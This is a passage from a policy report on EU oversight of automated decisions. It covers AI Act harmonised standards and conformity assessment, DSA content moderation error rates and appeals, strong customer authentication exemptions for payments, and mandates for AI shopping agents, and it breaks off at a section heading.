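The Commission has taken a similar position on minutes. In August 2025 it told Corporate Europe Observatory that the responsible department did not receive agendas and minutes directly and held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. Yet five officials from the unit that supervises the AI Act can log in to the committee's folders. In the letter opening the inquiry, the European Ombudsman also quotes the Commission as citing personal data protection and copyright as reasons for keeping the minutes from the public. Protecting personal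 data is a reason to remove names from the minutes, but hardly a reason to withhold the arguments.

### Who can challenge it

Private organisations write harmonised standards, but the CJEU can interpret them. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), an Irish builder sued the supplier of the stone it had used under a youth centre in Dublin, after the floors cracked. Part of the dispute was whether the stone met a harmonised standard. The court held that such standards form part of EU law, partly because the Commission initiates, manages and monitors their drafting.

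The judgment is also useful to people harmed by a product, because the judges held that an Irish court deciding whether the builder had received satisfactory goods was not bound by the presumption attached to the standard. They were interpreting an older law on construction products, so this does not settle how a court would treat an AI provider. Still, someone who sues over a wrongly refused loan could argue that compliance with EN 18286 satisfies the regulator but does not decide the claim for damages.

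*James Elliott* also makes the Commission responsible for monitoring the drafting in detail and checking the final text. The Commission accepts this but says it has no power to interfere with the technical content if the procedure is correct and the text matches the law. Pass marks and test methods are mostly technical content, although they may determine how many wrongful refusals a supplier can accept.

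After citation, a member state or the European Parliament can lodge a formal objection if a standard does not fully meet the legal requirements. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. An applicant who was refused a loan, or a group acting for many such applicants, cannot lodge an objection and has to persuade a government or the Parliament to do so.

If a standard is inadequate, the Commission can write common specifications, which have a similar legal effect. Voters and courts could hold the Commission responsible for these more easily than a committee whose members' affiliations are secret, but the specifications would draw on less of the committee's expertise. In February 2026 the Commission said it was not planning any common specifications for the AI Act, but would reconsider if it found the finished standards unsatisfactory.

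Residents and organisations in the EU can complain to the European Ombudsman, and Corporate Europe Observatory did so. The inquiry opened on 26 September 2025, according to its case page, European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2025). The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission about its review of the standards, the transparency of the process and the range of people involved. After the Commission replied, she asked for a meeting between her team and Commission officials.

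The inquiry led the European Ombudsman to request more transparency on 27 November 2026. The Ombudsman cannot compel an institution to comply, and the Commission does not run CEN and CENELEC, so both the Commission and the standards organisations could resist the request. The Commission can still put pressure on the standards organisations, because it decides which standards to cite and helps to fund their work. Its request for AI standards already obliges them to report every six months, including on who takes part, and its next request for standards could require them to publish participants' affiliations.

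### Who verifies compliance

For most high-risk systems under the AI Act, including credit scoring, the provider checks its own compliance, and no outsider has to review the system before anyone uses it. The provider examines its quality system and technical documentation, then declares that the system meets the Act.

Some biometric systems need an assessment by a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to check products. According to slides for a webinar on EN 18286 by BSI (2026), the British standards and testing organisation, a notified body can demand further evidence or tests, and it must carry out its own tests if it is not satisfied with the provider's.

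Under Article 43 of the AI Act, providers of biometric systems can generally choose self-assessment if they have fully applied harmonised standards. Otherwise, an outside examiner, called a notified body, must assess their systems. Each newly cited standard therefore brings these providers closer to having the choice of self-assessment. EN 18286 alone is not enough, because it covers only one of the relevant duties.

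Outside assessment can also fail. The French manufacturer PIP made breast implants with cheap industrial silicone that did not meet the required quality. The German testing company TÜV Rheinland, a notified body, had assessed PIP's quality system, the kind of system EN 18286 covers. It made eight announced visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008 but never examined the business records or had an implant tested. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who received PIP implants in 2008, had them removed in 2012 and sued TÜV Rheinland for 40,000 euros.

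In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the CJEU held that notified bodies had no general duty under the medical devices law of the time to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. They had to take all necessary steps only if there was evidence that a device might not comply. A notified body could therefore meet its obligations even though a device was dangerous. The court left it to national law whether patients could claim damages from a notified body, so they could not count on EU law for compensation.

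The EU later required unannounced visits to medical device manufacturers at least once every five years. The AI Act provides for notified bodies to audit quality systems periodically but does not require the audits to be unannounced.

One part of PIP's deception would be easier to detect in software. A notified body can record a cryptographic fingerprint of the version it tested, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and compare it with the fingerprint of the version a customer runs. To make the same comparison with implants, an inspector would have had to cut some open. But a supplier may have legitimate reasons to update its software every week, and each update would change the fingerprint, so somebody would have to decide which updates needed a new test. A credit scoring supplier that assesses its own software makes that decision alone unless a regulator intervenes.

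### A certificate in place of a named decision-maker

A regulator investigating a complaint about a wrongful loan refusal can learn different things at different banks. At one bank, a named officer approved the refusal. At another, a program sent it, and the supplier can show a certificate for its quality system or, more often, its own declaration.

| Question | Named loan officer | Certified or self-declared quality system |
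|---|---|---|
| Why did this applicant get a refusal? | The officer's account of the file, which may be a rationalisation | The logged inputs, score and software version |
| Did others get the same wrongful refusal? | Only what the officer remembers or noted down | A search of the logs can find similar cases |
| What did anyone check before the first refusal? | Training and past performance | Test plans and results |
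| Could anyone have made an exception? | Yes, if the officer had the authority | Only if the designers provided a way |
| Who is responsible? | The officer, perhaps unfairly | The company and the managers it assigned |

Automation helps the regulator most with errors that repeat. If a software update started to misread birth dates in March, the regulator could use the logs to count the affected applicants, and one instruction to the supplier could correct the fault at every bank that used the program. If loan officers had made the same error, the regulator would need to reopen files one by one.

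Replacing an officer with a certified system removes a witness who could have acted differently in the particular case. An officer can say that the applicant phoned to explain the mistake, or that the manager discouraged exceptions. Logs contain only events that someone chose to record. The certificate predates the decision and shows, at best, that the company had suitable procedures when the assessor looked.

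A shared standard can also spread an omission. If its test methods do not cover mistyped birth dates, suppliers that follow it may all pass with the same gap. Loan officers at twenty banks would make different mistakes, and one of them might notice the problem. Correcting the standard would also take longer. A bank can give its officers new instructions the same day, while EN 18286 took almost three and a half years from the Commission's first request to its citation.

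Because Article 17 requires a provider to assign responsibilities to managers and staff, a regulator can still ask, by name, who approved the software's release, who accepted its error rate and on what evidence. The manager who accepted the error rate may be able to justify refusing 2 per cent of applicants by mistake, but will usually know nothing about the adult whose file gave an age of 15.

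## Content moderation on large platforms

Content moderation means deciding which posts, videos, product listings and accounts an online platform removes, restricts or leaves up. Platforms never had a person approve every post before it appeared, so automation has mainly replaced moderators who looked at posts afterwards, often because another user had reported them. TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2026, down from 6,354 in October 2024, according to *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (Drecksler, 2026). In the first half of 2026 it removed about 104 million uploads, 94.1 per cent of them without human review.

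### From a list of known files to a complaint

Platforms typically start by checking a new upload against a list of files that somebody has already judged unlawful, such as images of child abuse, or that a film studio has asked them to block. They store a *hash* of each listed file, a short code calculated from its content, and compare it with the hash of the upload. They use perceptual hashes, which change only slightly when the picture changes slightly, because the cryptographic hashes that suit software versions would change completely if someone saved a photo again in a smaller size. Two files count as copies if their hashes differ in no more than a set number of digits.

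Somebody has to choose how many digits two picture hashes can differ by and still count as a match. Suppose the hashes have 64 binary digits and a platform compares 10 million uploaded pictures with a list of a million files, which makes 10 trillion comparisons. If unrelated pictures had random hashes, a tolerance of four digits would produce less than one false match on average, and a tolerance of eight would produce about 2,800. Real pictures resemble each other more than random codes do, so the true numbers are probably higher.

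Uploads that don't match known prohibited material go to classifiers, which are models trained on posts that people have labelled. A classifier gives each post a score for how likely it is to break a particular rule. The platform removes posts above a threshold, may send those in a middle range to a moderator, and leaves the rest up. After a removal, the user gets a notice and can complain.

Matching files against a list resembles applying a rule. Two engineers with the same list and the same tolerance will get the same result, and an outsider can repeat the test. A person made the judgement earlier, by putting the file on the list. A classifier scores posts that nobody has judged, so its score takes the place of that judgement. Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman, in Verfassungsblog's *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (2024), give the example of a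 system that confuses news reports about terrorism with recruitment propaganda. Checking a new video against a list of known files would not show which of the two it is.

If someone adds a lawful file to a matching system's reference database, the platform removes every copy, and a moderator who restores one copy leaves the others down. Griffin and Stallman therefore recommend looking for flaws in how files enter the database, for example in YouTube's Content ID, which searches for copies of files that rightsholders supply.

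A match also does not show why someone posted the file, and the purpose can decide whether uploading a song or film clip is lawful. Purpose hardly matters for images of child abuse, which people copy in great numbers. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company sent over 2 million reports about shared or re-shared images and videos of this kind to the American clearing house for such cases in the last quarter of 2025.

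### Why an accurate classifier can be mostly wrong

Suppose users upload 10 million posts, of which 0.1 per cent, or 10,000, are illegal. A classifier correctly classifies 99 per cent of both the illegal and the lawful posts. It removes 9,900 illegal posts, but also 1 per cent of the 9,990,000 lawful ones, which is 99,900. Only about 9 per cent of its removals are therefore correct.

The share of correct removals is

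p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of posts that are illegal (the *base rate*), s the share of illegal posts that the classifier catches, and f the share of lawful posts that it wrongly removes. When p is tiny, f has to be tinier still.

| Illegal posts | Lawful posts wrongly removed | Correct removals | Wrong removals | Share of removals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 9,900 | 99,900 | 9% |
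| 0.1% | 0.1% | 9,900 | 9,990 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 9,900 | 999 | 91% |
| 5% | 1% | 495,000 | 95,000 | 84% |

The last row explains why the same classifier might work well on spam and badly on terrorist propaganda, which is much rarer.

Human reviewers are far more useful here than in the lending examples, because so many of the automated removals are wrong. If reviewers restored only half of the 99,900 lawful posts and mistakenly restored 5 per cent of the 9,900 illegal ones, they would correct 49,950 errors and make 495 new ones. But at 30 seconds a post, reviewing all 109,800 removals would take 915 hours, so a platform that receives 10 million posts a day would need 114 people working eight-hour days.

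Platforms can avoid most of this work by raising the threshold, but they then miss more illegal posts. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) states that more than 90 per cent of removals on Facebook and more than 87 per cent on Instagram were correct, both far above 9 per cent. Meta also expresses the errors as less than 0.1 per cent of everything people post. Both measures describe the same mistakes, but for someone whose post has been removed, the chance that the removal was wrong is up to about one in ten. Neither measure counts harmful posts that stayed up.

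Meta expects newer language models to make fewer mistakes and to need less human review in areas that are easy to automate. In one of its tests, such a model beat both the company's existing automation and its human reviewers at detecting scammers who impersonate celebrities. This result is plausible because whether a celebrity runs an account can be checked, but it is weaker evidence of how well such models judge insults and jokes.

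Software can also fail suddenly. In late 2025, a bug more than doubled Meta's wrongful removals for what the company called a very brief period. Live monitoring of removal volumes could detect such a jump and trigger a return to human intervention.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022, whose adopted text the Council of the EU published, does not require a person to approve a removal before it takes effect. It attaches duties to the decision instead:

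- The platform must tell the user the specific reasons, and whether it used automated means to detect the content or to decide (Article 17).
- It must publish, at least once a year, indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of its automated tools, as well as the number of complaints and reversals (Article 15).
- It must accept complaints free of charge for at least six months, including from people who reported a post that it left up, and reverse unfounded decisions without undue delay (Article 20).
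- It must decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means" (Article 20(6)).

Small firms are exempt from the complaint duties. Where a suspension seriously affects someone's income, Article 22 of the GDPR may apply as well.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) sets no maximum error rate, so a platform that reported that 10 per cent of its removals were wrongful would have met its duty to report. According to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, the largest platforms must undergo an independent audit every year, and the first reports in a common format appeared in February 2026. Its *Harmonised transparency reports under DSA bring enhanced clarity* states that anyone can now compare the volume of decisions across platforms. Comparing error rates would also require platforms to check their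 removals in the same way.

Lawyers disagree about how much human work Article 20(6) requires. Griffin and Stallman argue that staff may supervise the complaint system without reading every complaint. They cite the word "supervision" and a recital that makes complaint-handling systems, not individual complaints, subject to human review. They propose that policy experts review representative samples of decisions, and that personal contact be reserved for people who lose their whole account.

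There are good policy reasons for this approach, since hurried reviewers perform poorly, but it is less convincing as a reading of the law. Article 20(6) applies to "decisions", and each answer to a complaint is a decision. If a platform's software rejected 99 out of 100 complaints without human review, and experts studied only the hundredth, the platform would have trouble showing that it had not decided the 99 solely by automated means.

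Meta's complaint form used to prevent users from giving reviewers information that the classifier lacked. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (October 2025) reported the preliminary finding that Meta did not let users challenge moderation decisions effectively. Users could neither say why they disagreed nor submit evidence, according to the Lithuanian broadcaster tv3.lt's *„Facebook“ ir „Instagram“ supaprastins pranešimų ir skundų teikimą ES*. Meta has promised a text field and room for three attachments, so a shop accused of selling counterfeits could send its supplier's invoices. On 30 November 2026 the Commission made the promises binding and gave Meta four months to comply, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026).

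### Copyright filters and Poland's challenge

Copyright law is where the EU comes closest to requiring platforms to filter content before publication. Under Article 17 of the 2019 copyright directive, large sharing platforms are liable for unlicensed uploads unless, among other things, they make best efforts to keep out works that rightsholders have identified. Poland asked the CJEU to strike this down. It argued, in passages reproduced in IPPT's *CJEU*, that algorithms would block lawful content before anyone had seen it.

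In *Poland v Parliament and Council* (C-401/19), decided in 2022, the Court of Justice of the EU accepted much of Poland's argument but upheld Article 17, with a condition. According to the digital-rights group EFF, the court found that Article 17 in practice requires automatic filtering, which interferes with freedom of expression, but that the directive's safeguards are adequate. The court's press release says the directive excludes measures that block lawful content at upload. A filter that might not distinguish adequately between lawful and unlawful content would breach users' right to freedom of expression.

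Matching alone cannot judge every upload correctly, because a 40-second film clip produces the same match in a pirated copy and in a parody. A legislator could set a numeric limit, for example by allowing every excerpt under 15 seconds. The filter would then let through short quotations, but also a 14-second clip of a football match's only goal, and it would still block the 40-second parody.

COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain, points out that the judges gave no criteria for deciding which uploads to presume lawful. They said only that platforms should not have to make an independent assessment of the content. Platforms can respect both the presumption and this limit if their filters block only obvious copies and leave doubtful uploads online until someone has looked at them. The rightsholder then bears the consequences of delay instead of the uploader.

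The word "adequately" in the judgment also does not specify an acceptable error rate. If 3 per cent of blocked uploads are parodies, quotations or licensed copies, an engineer cannot tell from the judgment whether the filter is lawful. Under the directive too, as Verfassungsblog notes, human review comes only after a complaint, and by then a topical post, such as a joke about a recent match, may have lost its audience.

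### How many decisions are automated, and how many are wrong

Platforms must send their statements of reasons to the European Commission's public *DSA Transparency Database*. In early September 2026 it held 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms for the previous 180 days, and 43 per cent of the decisions were fully automated. That share is a poor measure of automation on social media because, as the blogger Maynard found, Google Shopping files the large majority of all statements, nearly always about product listings. TikTok's figure of 94.1 per cent better reflects how videos are moderated.

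Social Media Today quotes TikTok as saying that 97.6 per cent of its automated decisions in the second half of 2025 were "confirmed as correct". If the same rate held in the first half of 2026, about 2.3 million of its automated removals were wrong, or almost 13,000 a day. TikTok (2025) had reported 99.2 per cent accuracy for the first half of 2025, but that figure covered its moderation systems as a whole, so the lower figure does not necessarily mean that the software got worse. Meta's error rate of about one in ten does not prove that it is four times as careless as TikTok, because measured error rates depend on who rechecks the removals, what they can see and whether they know what the machine decided.

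The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own systems and that platforms reversed 30 per cent of them. The Commission presents these almost 50 million reversals as a success for users' rights, but in each case the platform also found that its first decision was wrong.

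### Whether appeals measure error

The 30 per cent is not the platforms' error rate, because people who appeal are not a random sample. Let e be the share of decisions that are wrong, a the share of wrongly treated users who appeal, and b the share of rightly treated users who appeal. If reviewers decide every appeal correctly, the share of appeals that succeed is

e × a / (e × a + (1 − e) × b)

This equals e only if a and b are the same. Very different error rates can therefore lie behind the same 30 per cent.

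| True error rate | How much likelier wronged users must be to appeal, for 30% of appeals to succeed |
|---|---|
| 2.4% | 17 times |
| 10% | 3.9 times |
| 30% | Equally likely |
| 50% | 0.4 times |

People whose posts were harmless probably appeal more often than spammers, so the true rate is likely to be below 30 per cent, but the appeals can't be used to work out how far below. At the present pace, platforms would make about 15 billion decisions in two years, so 165 million appeals would be roughly 1 per cent of the total. The comparison is crude because many of those decisions concern shopping listings, but the appeals are very unlikely to be representative of the other 99 per cent.

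The reversal rate also depends on the reviewers. A platform could lower it by rejecting more complaints regardless of merit, and a regulator that treated a low rate as a sign of quality would reward this.

A random sample avoids these problems. If qualified people rechecked 10,000 removals chosen at random and found 10 per cent wrong, the true rate would lie within about 0.6 percentage points of that, assuming the checkers were right. Missed posts are harder to count. In the base-rate example, the classifier leaves up 100 illegal posts among almost 9.9 million, so a checker would have to read about 99,000 to find one. A platform therefore has to search mainly among posts with fairly high scores or posts that users report.

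### Taking the dispute outside the platform

Users can also take a dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) count eleven such bodies in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*, all free for users and paid for by the platforms. The bodies' decisions do not bind the platforms.

Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, one of the eleven, handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). The Journal's *Social media platforms failing to remove reported fraud content* gives the centre's latest results, for October 2025 to September 2026. The centre received 43,000 disputes and decided more than 16,800. It could examine the content in nearly 5,000 of these and disagreed with the platform in 74 per cent of them. In another 10,000, mostly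 about suspended accounts, the user won by default because the platform did not supply the content. In 1,950, the platform won because the law did not cover the dispute.

Users won about four in five decisions, but the centre had reviewed the content and found the platform wrong in only about 22 per cent of them. The other wins were defaults, decided without a review of the content, and may include many cases where the suspension was justified. The German article *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren* reports that in the year to March 2026, Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of over 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended accounts. Users won only about a third of the suspension disputes that the centre could examine. Meta may have supplied content mainly for its strongest cases, so this share is not a reliable estimate for the rest.

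Appeals Centre Europe reported a 59 per cent rate of disagreement with platforms in the year to March 2026, which rose to 74 per cent in the year to September. A change in the mix of cases could explain much of the rise. The newer figures include 1,000 disputes about suspected scams that platforms had left up after a report, and the centre found a violation in 86 per cent of them. Many of the errors that reach the centre are therefore failures to remove content, which users can contest only after they notice the post and report it.

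Sullivan and colleagues blame the fees for the large number of cases. A laboratory experiment by Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec, which influenced the DSA's first draft, found that outside dispute settlement made platforms' decisions more accurate. But complainants in the experiment paid a noticeable fee, refunded only if they won, and the decisions were binding. The final law lets dispute bodies charge users a nominal fee, but they compete for users and now charge nothing. Sullivan and colleagues think this rewards quantity over quality. They write from a partnership that convenes a working group of platforms, which pay for the disputes, and they call for empirical study. A fee would also deter some people with good cases, who are already few.

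The Journal's examples include an Instagram account that Meta had banned under its counterfeiting rules, though it appeared to belong to a real Italian shop selling authentic goods. A successful dispute may restore the account, but it does not recover the sales the shop lost in the meantime. The DSA makes platforms liable under national law for damage they cause by breaching their duties. A platform that bans the wrong shop, gives its reasons and handles the complaint properly may not have breached any of those duties, in which case the shop bears the loss.

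### Reviews of Meta's own product changes

In May 2025 the American broadcaster NPR reported, from internal documents, that Meta also planned to automate up to 90 per cent of its staff reviews of product changes for privacy and other risks. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision. Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complex ones. Unlike the removal of a post, a product change can normally be rejected by a person before it takes effect, so Meta would be giving up real prior approval. Whether a decision goes back to a person would depend on answers from the team that wants to launch, which has an interest in a low-risk result. If the program wrongly approves a change, users receive no statement of reasons to appeal against.

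## Online payments and the customer's confirmation

Customers in the EU normally have to confirm an online payment before the money leaves their account, whereas platforms usually remove a post first and let the user complain afterwards. The prior approval comes from the customer instead of an employee. Customers are well placed to give it because they know whether they are trying to buy something, which a bank clerk could not look up.

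A bank may skip the customer's confirmation for payments it rates as low-risk, but only while its fraud rate stays within a legal limit. Neither the AI Act nor the DSA sets a maximum error rate, so payments are a rare case in which the law sets a numerical condition for leaving a person out.

### What the customer confirms

The duty comes from the EU's Payment Services Directive of 2015, and the details are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), which has applied since 14 September 2019. Its title includes the term "regulatory technical standards", but the rules are binding law, unlike the standards of CEN and CENELEC.

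Under *strong customer authentication*, customers prove their identity with at least two kinds of evidence: something they know (a password), something they have (a phone) or something they are (a fingerprint). The bank's software turns the evidence into a single-use code. The bank must block further attempts, at least temporarily, after no more than five consecutive failures.

For online payments, the bank must also show the customer the amount and the payee, and the code is valid only for that amount and payee. Lawyers call this dynamic linking. If malware changes an €80 payment to a shoe shop into €800, or substitutes another payee, the code stops working.

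Dynamic linking does not protect a customer who approves the wrong payment. If a caller pretending to be from the bank persuades the customer to move €800 to a "safe account", the screen shows the correct amount and payee, the customer confirms both, and the code is valid.

### When the bank may skip it

Some exemptions depend only on the amount or the payee. A bank can accept online payments of up to €30 without confirmation until they add up to more than €100. A thief with stolen card details could make four payments of €28, but the fifth would need confirmation because the first four total €112. The bank may instead count payments, up to a limit of five. Customers can also add a shop to a list of trusted payees, confirming once, and then pay it without further confirmation.

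The exemption for low-risk payments is more ambitious. The bank checks each payment in real time for signs of fraud, such as abnormal spending, an unusual device, malware or an odd location, and combines what it knows into a risk score. The bank chooses its own model and cut-off, while the law limits the result by setting a maximum fraud rate for each size of payment.

| Payments up to | Maximum fraud rate, cards | Maximum fraud rate, credit transfers |
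|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The fraud rate is

value of unauthorised or fraudulent remote payments / value of all remote payments of that type

over a rolling period of 90 days. Money that the bank later recovers still counts as fraud.

Suppose a bank's customers make €1 billion of online card payments in a quarter, of which €700,000 is fraudulent. The fraud rate is 0.07 per cent, so the bank can skip the customer's confirmation only on payments up to €100. It would have to cut fraud to €600,000 to raise that limit to €250, and to €100,000 to reach the highest limit. If the payments were credit transfers, the bank could not use the exemption at all at this rate.

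The limit applies to all the bank's remote payments of one type, including those that customers confirmed. In the example, the bank might have let €200 million through unconfirmed, with €400,000 of fraud, while the other €800 million had €300,000 of fraud. Fraud on the unconfirmed payments would be 0.2 per cent, well above the 0.13 per cent limit, but the bank would still comply. Applying the limit to all payments also makes the higher bands hard to reach. Someone who submitted a question to the European Banking Authority (EBA) objected that few providers would ever qualify for those bands. The EBA replied by citing the rule that the rate covers both confirmed and exempted payments.

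An auditor has to check the method, the model and the reported fraud rates every year. In the first year, and at least every three years after that, the auditor must come from outside the bank. The fraud rates on which the exemption depends are therefore checked by an outsider, whereas most providers of high-risk AI systems assess themselves.

### What brings the customer back

Two triggers can bring the customer back to confirm payments. One applies to individual payments. If the real-time check finds a warning sign, the bank can no longer treat the payment as low-risk, and the customer has to confirm it unless another exemption applies. The burden is small, because a false alarm takes an honest customer only a few seconds, whereas a driver lost income when Uber's software suspended an account.

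The other trigger applies to the whole exemption. A bank must report to its supervisor as soon as its fraud rate exceeds a limit, and must stop using the exemption in that band once the rate has exceeded the limit for two consecutive quarters. It can resume after one quarter within the limit, once it has notified the supervisor and supplied evidence.

| Quarter | Fraud rate, cards | Payments up to €100 | Payments from €100 to €250 |
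|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | May skip | May skip |
| 2 | 0.07% | May skip | May skip, but must report |
| 3 | 0.08% | May skip | Must stop |
| 4 | 0.06% | May skip | May resume |

The rule is precise enough for software to apply, but it is slow. A bank whose rate alternated between 0.10 and 0.06 per cent would average 0.08 per cent and never have to stop, because it would never exceed the limit twice in a row. Customers may also not discover a fraud until months later, after the quarter's figures are complete.

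### Who pays when nobody confirmed

The slowness matters less than it would elsewhere, because a provider that skips strong authentication becomes liable for unauthorised payments. Either the customer's bank or the shop's payment firm can use an exemption. Under the next version of the law, which the Council of the EU and the European Parliament have agreed, customers bear no loss if either of them did so. If the shop's payment firm chose to skip the confirmation, it has to compensate the customer's bank.

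A payment firm that removes the human step therefore pays for the errors that the step would have caught, so it has a reason to set its cut-off sensibly even if no inspector checks it. At Cigna, by contrast, the patient bore the loss unless someone challenged the denial.

A rough calculation shows why the limits tighten as payments grow. Suppose confirmation would cut fraud on a group of payments from 0.08 to 0.04 per cent and takes 20 seconds of a customer's time, which costs about 8 cents at €15 an hour. On a €100 payment, confirmation prevents 4 cents of expected fraud, so skipping it makes sense. On a €500 payment, it prevents 20 cents. The fraud prevented equals the cost of the customer's time at a little over €200.

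### What the fraud figures show

The best data come from the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) by the EBA and the European Central Bank (ECB), which covers the European Economic Area (EEA). Payment fraud there came to €4.2 billion in 2024, 17 per cent more than the year before. Credit transfers accounted for €2.5 billion and cards for €1.3 billion. Fraud made up about 0.002 per cent of the value of all payments, but 0.091 per cent for remote card payments. A bank with that remote card rate could use the low-risk exemption only for payments up to €100.

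Within the EEA, card payments without strong authentication had twice the fraud rate of those with it. This suggests that confirmation works, but banks decide which payments to exempt, so the comparison is not a controlled test. Among credit transfers, the confirmed ones had the higher fraud rate. The EBA and ECB attribute this to banks asking for confirmation on larger and riskier transfers, while many exempted transfers go between a customer's own accounts.

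The rates for remote card payments without strong authentication differ widely by the reason for skipping it.

| Reason for skipping | Fraud rate, first half of 2024 | Fraud rate, second half of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer had listed the payee as trusted | 0.03% | 0.02% |
| Bank's risk analysis rated the payment low-risk | 0.09% | 0.08% |
| Small amount | 0.10% | 0.11% |
| Recurring payment | 0.14% | 0.13% |
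| Merchant collected under an earlier mandate | 0.15% | 0.12% |
| Other | 0.18% | 0.16% |

Payments that the banks' software rated low-risk had about the same fraud rate as remote card payments overall. That is a modest result for a system meant to pick out safe payments, particularly because the overall rate includes payments to shops outside the EEA, where card fraud is far more common. The software may still be working as intended if criminals target payments they expect to pass without confirmation, as the EBA and ECB suspect they do.

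Providers reported a quarter of the remote card payments without strong authentication as "other", meaning outside the rules altogether. The EBA and ECB doubt that so many qualify. Numeric limits on exemptions do little to restrict these payments, because providers don't report them under an exemption.

The customer's confirmation protects least against the fastest-growing type of fraud, in which criminals manipulate the payer. This type made up about three quarters of credit transfer fraud by value in 2024, up from about two thirds in 2023. The ECB (2025) concluded that strong authentication remains effective against the kinds of fraud it was designed for, but that new kinds are on the rise.

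Customers who are manipulated into making a payment also tend to bear the loss. They bore about 85 per cent of losses from credit transfer fraud in 2024, compared with 38 per cent for cards. One likely reason, according to the EBA and ECB, is that banks treat every payment with strong authentication as one the customer authorised. The same confirmation that protects customers from a thief with a stolen password then becomes evidence against them when they have been deceived. The customer is like an operator in a "moral crumple zone", who is blamed for being the last person to press the button.

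### The new Payment Services Regulation

The EU is about to replace the 2015 directive with a Payment Services Regulation and a new directive. The Council adopted its position in late October 2026, and the Parliament's economic affairs committee has since approved the regulation by 45 votes to two, according to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026). The full Parliament has provisionally scheduled its vote for 14 December 2026 and could change the text only with an absolute majority of its members. The main fraud rules would apply 21 months after the regulation enters into force, probably between November 2028 and January 2029.

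The regulation keeps strong customer authentication, but the EBA is to draft new exemptions, including new rules on calculating fraud rates, so the limits of 0.13, 0.06 and 0.01 per cent may change. The regulation also weakens the link between confirming a payment and being liable for fraud. Under the agreed text, a record that the customer authenticated a payment is not necessarily enough to prove that they authorised it. The bank must ask what happened before deciding that the customer consented or was grossly negligent, and it cannot infer either from the customer's silence alone.

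If a fraudster impersonates the customer's own bank through channels that appear to be the bank's, the bank must refund the full amount, provided the customer reports the fraud promptly to the bank and the police and was not grossly negligent. According to The Paypers, this right does not cover investment scams, romance scams or callers posing as police officers. Banks may be able to recover some of the money from online platforms, but according to Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026), this depends partly on how the platform handled the illegal content.

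The agreed text adds controls for customers who are under pressure at the moment of confirming:

- The bank must suspend a payment if it has objective reasons to suspect fraud. If it does not, the customer bears no loss. An unusual payment is not enough by itself.
- Customers can set spending limits, which the bank cannot change on its own. If a customer raises a limit remotely, the increase takes four hours to take effect, unless they have opted out of the delay beforehand.
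- Customers who report a stolen card or ask the bank to unblock one must be able to reach a person free of charge, at least during business hours.

The spending limit is almost a hard limit because a customer on the phone to a fraudster cannot click past it. A request to opt out of the delay is also delayed. A fraudster could wait the four hours, but the customer would then have time to call someone else.

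### Mandates for AI agents that buy

An AI shopping agent can search, compare and pay while the customer is asleep, so nobody is there to confirm the payment. Google, Visa and Mastercard have responded with protocols that replace the confirmation with signed data. A *mandate* here is a digital record of what the customer has allowed. The customer's device signs it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If somebody later changes a price limit from €120 to €1,200, the check fails, much as a changed amount invalidates the code in dynamic linking.

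Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, works in two main ways. If the customer is present, the shop signs the basket's contents and price, and the customer then signs the same basket. If the customer is absent, they sign an "intent mandate" beforehand, which sets conditions such as a maximum price and an expiry date, and the agent may buy once it finds an offer that meets those conditions. A separate payment mandate shows the card network and the customer's bank that an agent was involved and whether the customer was present.

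Visa and Mastercard started with other parts of the problem. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol (October 2025), the agent signs its requests to a shop's website so the shop can tell an approved agent from a malicious bot. Mastercard's Agent Pay (April 2025) gives the agent a token, a substitute card number that works only for that agent. In March 2026 Mastercard added Verifiable Intent, a signed record developed with Google that links the customer's instructions to the resulting purchase.

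In the customer-absent arrangement, the customer approves a class of purchases once, in advance. Among card payments made under such standing approvals, fraud was rare where customers had listed a payee as trusted, and five or six times as common where merchants collected under an earlier mandate.

An open mandate also fits awkwardly into EU law. If a customer tells an agent to buy running shoes for up to €120 from any shop, there is no specific amount or payee for the code to match. The agent's provider has a few ways round this:

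- The agent stops at the checkout and the customer confirms the final basket, which restores the human step.
- The bank treats the purchase as low-risk and accepts the liability. Its checks look for unusual devices and behaviour, however, and may well react to shopping software that runs in a data centre.
- The customer lists certain shops as trusted payees, and the agent buys only there.
- The customer gives one merchant a mandate, confirmed once, and the merchant collects later payments itself. The agent then cannot look for a better price elsewhere.

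The new regulation would require strong authentication when someone orders a tokenised payment instrument remotely, which seems to cover an agent's token. Customers could set a separate spending limit for each instrument. They could also withdraw consent to a series of payments at any time, and any later payment in the series would count as unauthorised.

### What a signed mandate does not settle

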